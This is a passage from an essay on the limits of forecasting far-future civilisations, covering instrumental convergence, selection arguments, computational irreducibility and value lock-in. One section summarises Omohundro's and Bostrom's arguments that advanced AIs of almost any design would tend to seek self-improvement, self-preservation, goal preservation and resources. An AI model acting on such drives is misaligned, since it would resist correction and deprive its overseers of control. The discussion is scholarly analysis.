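Exploratory engineering is much less useful for predicting what anyone will do than what they could do. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a major government could plausibly set up a small mine on Mercury today, but is unlikely to try. Their separate discussion of motives relies on political arguments. For example, a government afraid that dissidents might escape could send "police probes" to most galaxies, even if it had no use for the galaxies themselves. This scenario is possible, but far less certain than calculations based on the rocket equation.

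Hanson raises a similar problem in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*. He accepts Drexler's claim that physics allows factories to build things atom by atom, but points out that this gives little indication of when such factories will exist. Technology could reach that point after a few centuries of growth at today's rate, or after millennia at a tenth of that rate. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* reports no obvious violation of physical law in Drexler's proposals but still describes difficulties with them.

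Confidence also falls as the plans get larger. In a 2014 MIRI interview, *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, Sandberg said that settling the Milky Way should be straightforward under the same assumptions, but that showing this would take much more work. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) considers what the probes would do on arrival and how they could send matter and energy home, and describes its own engineering as extremely speculative.

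Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research doesn't effectively stop. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where someone pours determines which corner fills first, but the whole box eventually fills. The conjecture would be false if some possible machine were too hard to develop no matter how long people tried. Bostrom also warns that people won't necessarily use a capability they have.

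### Means that suit almost any end

To predict what a civilisation will use computation for, a forecaster needs to know something about its goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that advanced artificial intelligences of any design would have drives, such as one to improve themselves, unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. For example, a civilisation that wants knowledge and one that wants happiness both have reason to stay in existence, keep their goals and gather energy.

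The inference assumes that a civilisation has fairly stable goals and chooses its actions for their effects. It also assumes that more resources would help with those goals and would be worth the effort and risk of getting them. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* relies on this reasoning. It grants that guessing the values of advanced civilisations may be futile, but assumes that more resources help with nearly all goals.

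Not every goal gives a civilisation reason to acquire more resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions the goal of using as few resources as possible. A civilisation that valued only knowledge shared by all its members would also gain little from galaxies with which it will lose contact. And a civilisation is not necessarily a single agent. Its members might each pursue their goals sensibly while the whole drifts in a direction none of them wanted.

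The philosopher Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory, asking what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. Even random desires make some choices more likely than others. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice of three. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent has a three-in-four chance of preferring the second door. Gallow found that such agents tend to keep their options open, preserve their desires and leave less to chance, but have no general tendency to pursue the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. His result weakens the claim that convergence follows from rationality alone. Resources may still be useful for most of the goals of real civilisations, since those goals are not random.

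Even where the thesis holds, it best predicts the early part of a civilisation's history. Once a civilisation has secured its stars, it no longer needs more means, and its final goals determine how it uses what it has. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay for the technology-ethics institute IEET, claims only that shared sub-goals make a superintelligence "slightly more predictable".

Bostrom also argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Some moral realists disagree, because they expect a sufficiently wise being to discover what is good and want it. If they are right, final goals would converge as well, and anyone who knew what was good could predict much more of the far future.

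### What competition leaves behind

Selection arguments predict which traits will become common without assumptions about what anyone wants. Hanson's race between settlers and Bostrom's society of unconscious machines are examples. These arguments apply only if groups differ, pass on their differences to their descendants, and grow at different rates because of them.

Weak inheritance can cancel an advantage. Suppose colonies that value speed start 1 per cent more daughter colonies than others, but 2 per cent of those daughters stop valuing speed. The fast group's size relative to the rest is then multiplied by 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, each generation, so its share shrinks. A singleton, meaning a single authority with no rivals, could also stop selection by preventing the faster group from growing. A selection argument therefore requires a prediction about who will be in charge, which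 competition alone doesn't determine.

Selection can also work without reproduction, by filtering. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that impatient civilisations may never begin projects that take a very long time, so only patient ones will act on the largest scales. This would apply to singletons too. The patience might have to be extreme. By the paper's figures, sleeping for 270 billion years would multiply the computing a civilisation could do by about 300 million, but a civilisation that discounted the future by even one part in ten billion a year wouldn't find the wait worthwhile. Ordinary patience might be enough if the civilisation discounted only for time it experienced, since it would sleep through the wait.

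### Discoveries that nobody can foretell

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history, because new knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. Anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper held that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

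His argument is strongest against predicting the content of discoveries. Someone can still know that a machine is possible without knowing how anyone will build it, as Tsiolkovsky did. Bostrom adds that ruling out even one scenario is a degree of prediction.

But discoveries can change what seems possible. In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated how long gravity could have kept the Sun hot. He concluded that people could not enjoy its light for many million years longer, unless there were sources of energy that nobody yet knew about. Nuclear fusion was such a source, and the Sun has about five billion years left. Other discoveries have made the future look less promising. Dyson's plan for endless life came to look less feasible 19 years after he published it, when astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. It therefore isn't obvious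 whether today's estimates are likely to be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

### A stronger player's moves

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge met a related limit as a young writer. He proposed a story about a person with greatly increased intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that Vinge couldn't write it and neither could anyone else. Vinge later argued that people couldn't foresee events once much more intelligent minds existed.

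Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, used chess to explain what this limit covers. A beginner who could predict a grandmaster's move in every position could play those moves and be just as strong. So a beginner can't reliably predict the moves, but can still predict that the grandmaster will win.

Suppose the beginner guesses each of the grandmaster's moves correctly 40 per cent of the time. The chance of guessing every move in a 40-move game is about 1 in 8 × 10¹⁵. To predict the result, the beginner can use the players' ratings. If the grandmaster's rating is D points higher, the grandmaster's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

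1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a difference of 800 points this is 0.99.

The beginner can do this because the aim and the rules of chess are clear. Some details also follow from the rules alone. A bishop that starts on a white square will never reach a black one, however good the player. The Landauer limit similarly constrains a civilisation that erases information, provided physicists have the laws of physics right.

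The comparison with a chess grandmaster fails because nobody knows what a far-future civilisation will be trying to do. A beginner who didn't know whether the grandmaster wanted to win, lose or arrange the pieces in a pattern could say little about the result. Even a beginner who correctly predicted a win couldn't say where the pieces would end up. Similarly, someone who knew that a civilisation would achieve its goal might still have no idea what its machines would look like.

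### Processes with no shortcut

Wolfram describes a limit on prediction that applies even to someone who knows all of a system's rules and its exact starting point. He argues that to predict a system, a predictor must reach the answer with less work than the system does. Astronomers can do this for an idealised planet, because a formula gives its position after any number of orbits. For many other systems, there may be no way to learn the outcome except to go through every step. Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. It follows from his equivalence principle, because a predictor no more sophisticated than the system can't be expected to reach the answer with less work.

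Some features of a system can be easy to predict even when others seem not to be. In the cellular automaton rule 30, the pattern that grows from a single black cell is exactly 2n + 1 cells wide after n steps, with a black cell at each end. But mathematicians haven't found a quick formula for the colour of the middle cell, or proved that none exists. Wolfram calls predictable features like the width "pockets of reducibility" and thinks that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them.

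The limits on far-future computing are a similar exception. We can know that a civilisation's probes won't travel faster than light without following its history. Irreducibility also allows rough predictions, just as an insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. It is not known whether anything about the culture of a billion-year-old civilisation is predictable in this way.

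### Purposes that don't exist yet

Wolfram thinks purposes are especially hard to foresee because people tend to understand a new one only once they live in the world the previous one created. In his 2022 essay on alien intelligence, he observes that it would be hard to explain walking on a treadmill to someone from a few hundred years ago. A farmer in 1700, who walked all day for work, would have to know about desk jobs, plentiful food and medical advice on exercise to understand why anyone would pay to walk in place. Without that context, the farmer might think the treadmill was a punishment, as it was in nineteenth-century British prisons.

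The farmer would still have understood the wish to be healthy. Trading cryptocurrencies, another of Wolfram's examples, is often an attempt to get rich. Both are new ways to pursue old goals, so they are weaker evidence against prediction than he suggests. His own research is a better example, because he says studying the incomprehensible behaviour of simple programs would have seemed pointless before a framework made it interesting.

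New purposes also change what counts as a resource. People knew about magnetic rocks before they used magnetism in compasses, motors and computer memory. An inventory of the universe's useful energy and matter could similarly omit things that nobody has a use for yet.

Wolfram makes one tentative guess about future purposes. People who no longer faced death or scarcity might struggle to choose among all possible aims, and might look for guidance to a time when those constraints narrowed the choice. Ours is the first period to record a decent fraction of what happens, so its purposes could have unusual influence. He admits that the guess may be self-serving. It also depends on future people caring about their origins, a purpose that could itself disappear.

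### Is computing the new clockwork?

If purposes and technology change so much, we may imagine that advanced civilisations compute mainly because we do. In the seventeenth century, when clocks were among the finest machines, Johannes Kepler compared the heavens to clockwork and René Descartes described animals as machines. Wolfram notes that definitions of life have also changed with technology. The ancient Greeks thought that anything that moved itself must be alive, but steam engines could move themselves too, and the Victorians looked to thermodynamics instead.

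Ideas about aliens have tended to follow the technology of their time. A few decades after the Suez Canal opened, the astronomer Percival Lowell argued that Martians had dug canals across their planet. In 1960, Freeman Dyson imagined civilisations surrounding their stars with places to live. Robert Bradbury filled the same space with computers in 1999, when millions of people had one at home.

The charge is weaker against the theory of computation, which is older than electronic computers. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others proposed very different definitions of what a step-by-step method can calculate, and these turned out to cover the same functions. Nobody has proved anything comparable about clockwork, and the result suggests that they had found something more general than a type of machine.

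The physical limits don't depend on whether anyone calls a process computation. The Landauer limit applies to anything that destroys information, including computers, brains and factories, so it would still constrain a civilisation that had never thought of computing.

None of this shows that computing is what a civilisation would care about. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* treats information processing and storage as good measures of how much value a civilisation could produce, partly because any action with a noticeable effect changes some information. But the fact that every such action changes information doesn't make the amount of information a good measure of the action's value. A prediction that a civilisation will compute a great deal could be correct and still miss most of what that civilisation does.

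### If values stopped changing

Much of the uncertainty about purposes comes from assuming that they will keep changing. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a civilisation could prevent this with artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can do essentially all the mental work that people can. They think institutions built on such machines could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The institutions could keep the kind of error-corrected record that Assadi describes, and consult stored copies of minds that understood the values whenever a new situation made the record unclear.

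For values to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk of a change must be below about seven in 100 million per century. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that the typical national constitution lasts only about 19 years. Digital institutions may last longer, because constitutions often fail when a new generation or ruler wants something different, and a digital institution need not have new generations. It would still have to survive outside attacks and mistakes in its original design.

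If a civilisation settled distant galaxies directly, in as few as two steps, its values would also have few generations to drift. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* adds that decisions made before launch could hold even after the colonies lost contact, especially if those decisions included a means of enforcement.

If a civilisation's values were fixed, someone who knew them could predict a great deal. For example, if it wanted only to run as many happy minds as possible, a forecaster could use its energy supply and the size of each mind to estimate roughly how many it would run over its whole future. Other values would be less useful for prediction. If a civilisation were permanently committed to letting people choose their own aims, a forecaster who knew this would still know little about what they would choose.

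Prediction is hard today because the values that would guide these civilisations aren't yet fixed. If a set of values were locked in, a trillion years of history could depend on decisions made in a few decades, and forecasters would first have to predict the politics of those decades.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Nobody has been able to check a forecast made a million years ahead, but forecasts based on physics have done well over shorter periods. In 1705, for example, Edmond Halley correctly predicted that a comet would return in about 1758.

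Forecasts about society and technology have a worse record. Bostrom cites the economist Robert Heilbroner's claim that, through prehistory and most of history, people expected the material conditions of life to stay the same. They were nearly right for thousands of years, but no one could have predicted from that record that the Industrial Revolution would prove them wrong within a few generations.

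In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that fewer than half had arrived by then, although about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 political experts over about two decades, mostly about events a few years away. On average the experts did no better than simple statistical rules.

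Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, blame "tunnel vision" for failed predictions about technology. They argue that forecasters project a technology forward and overlook the society around it, which also shapes how the technology develops. A forecaster writing in 1967 about the year 2000 could at least study the society of the time, but nobody can do that for a civilisation a billion years old.
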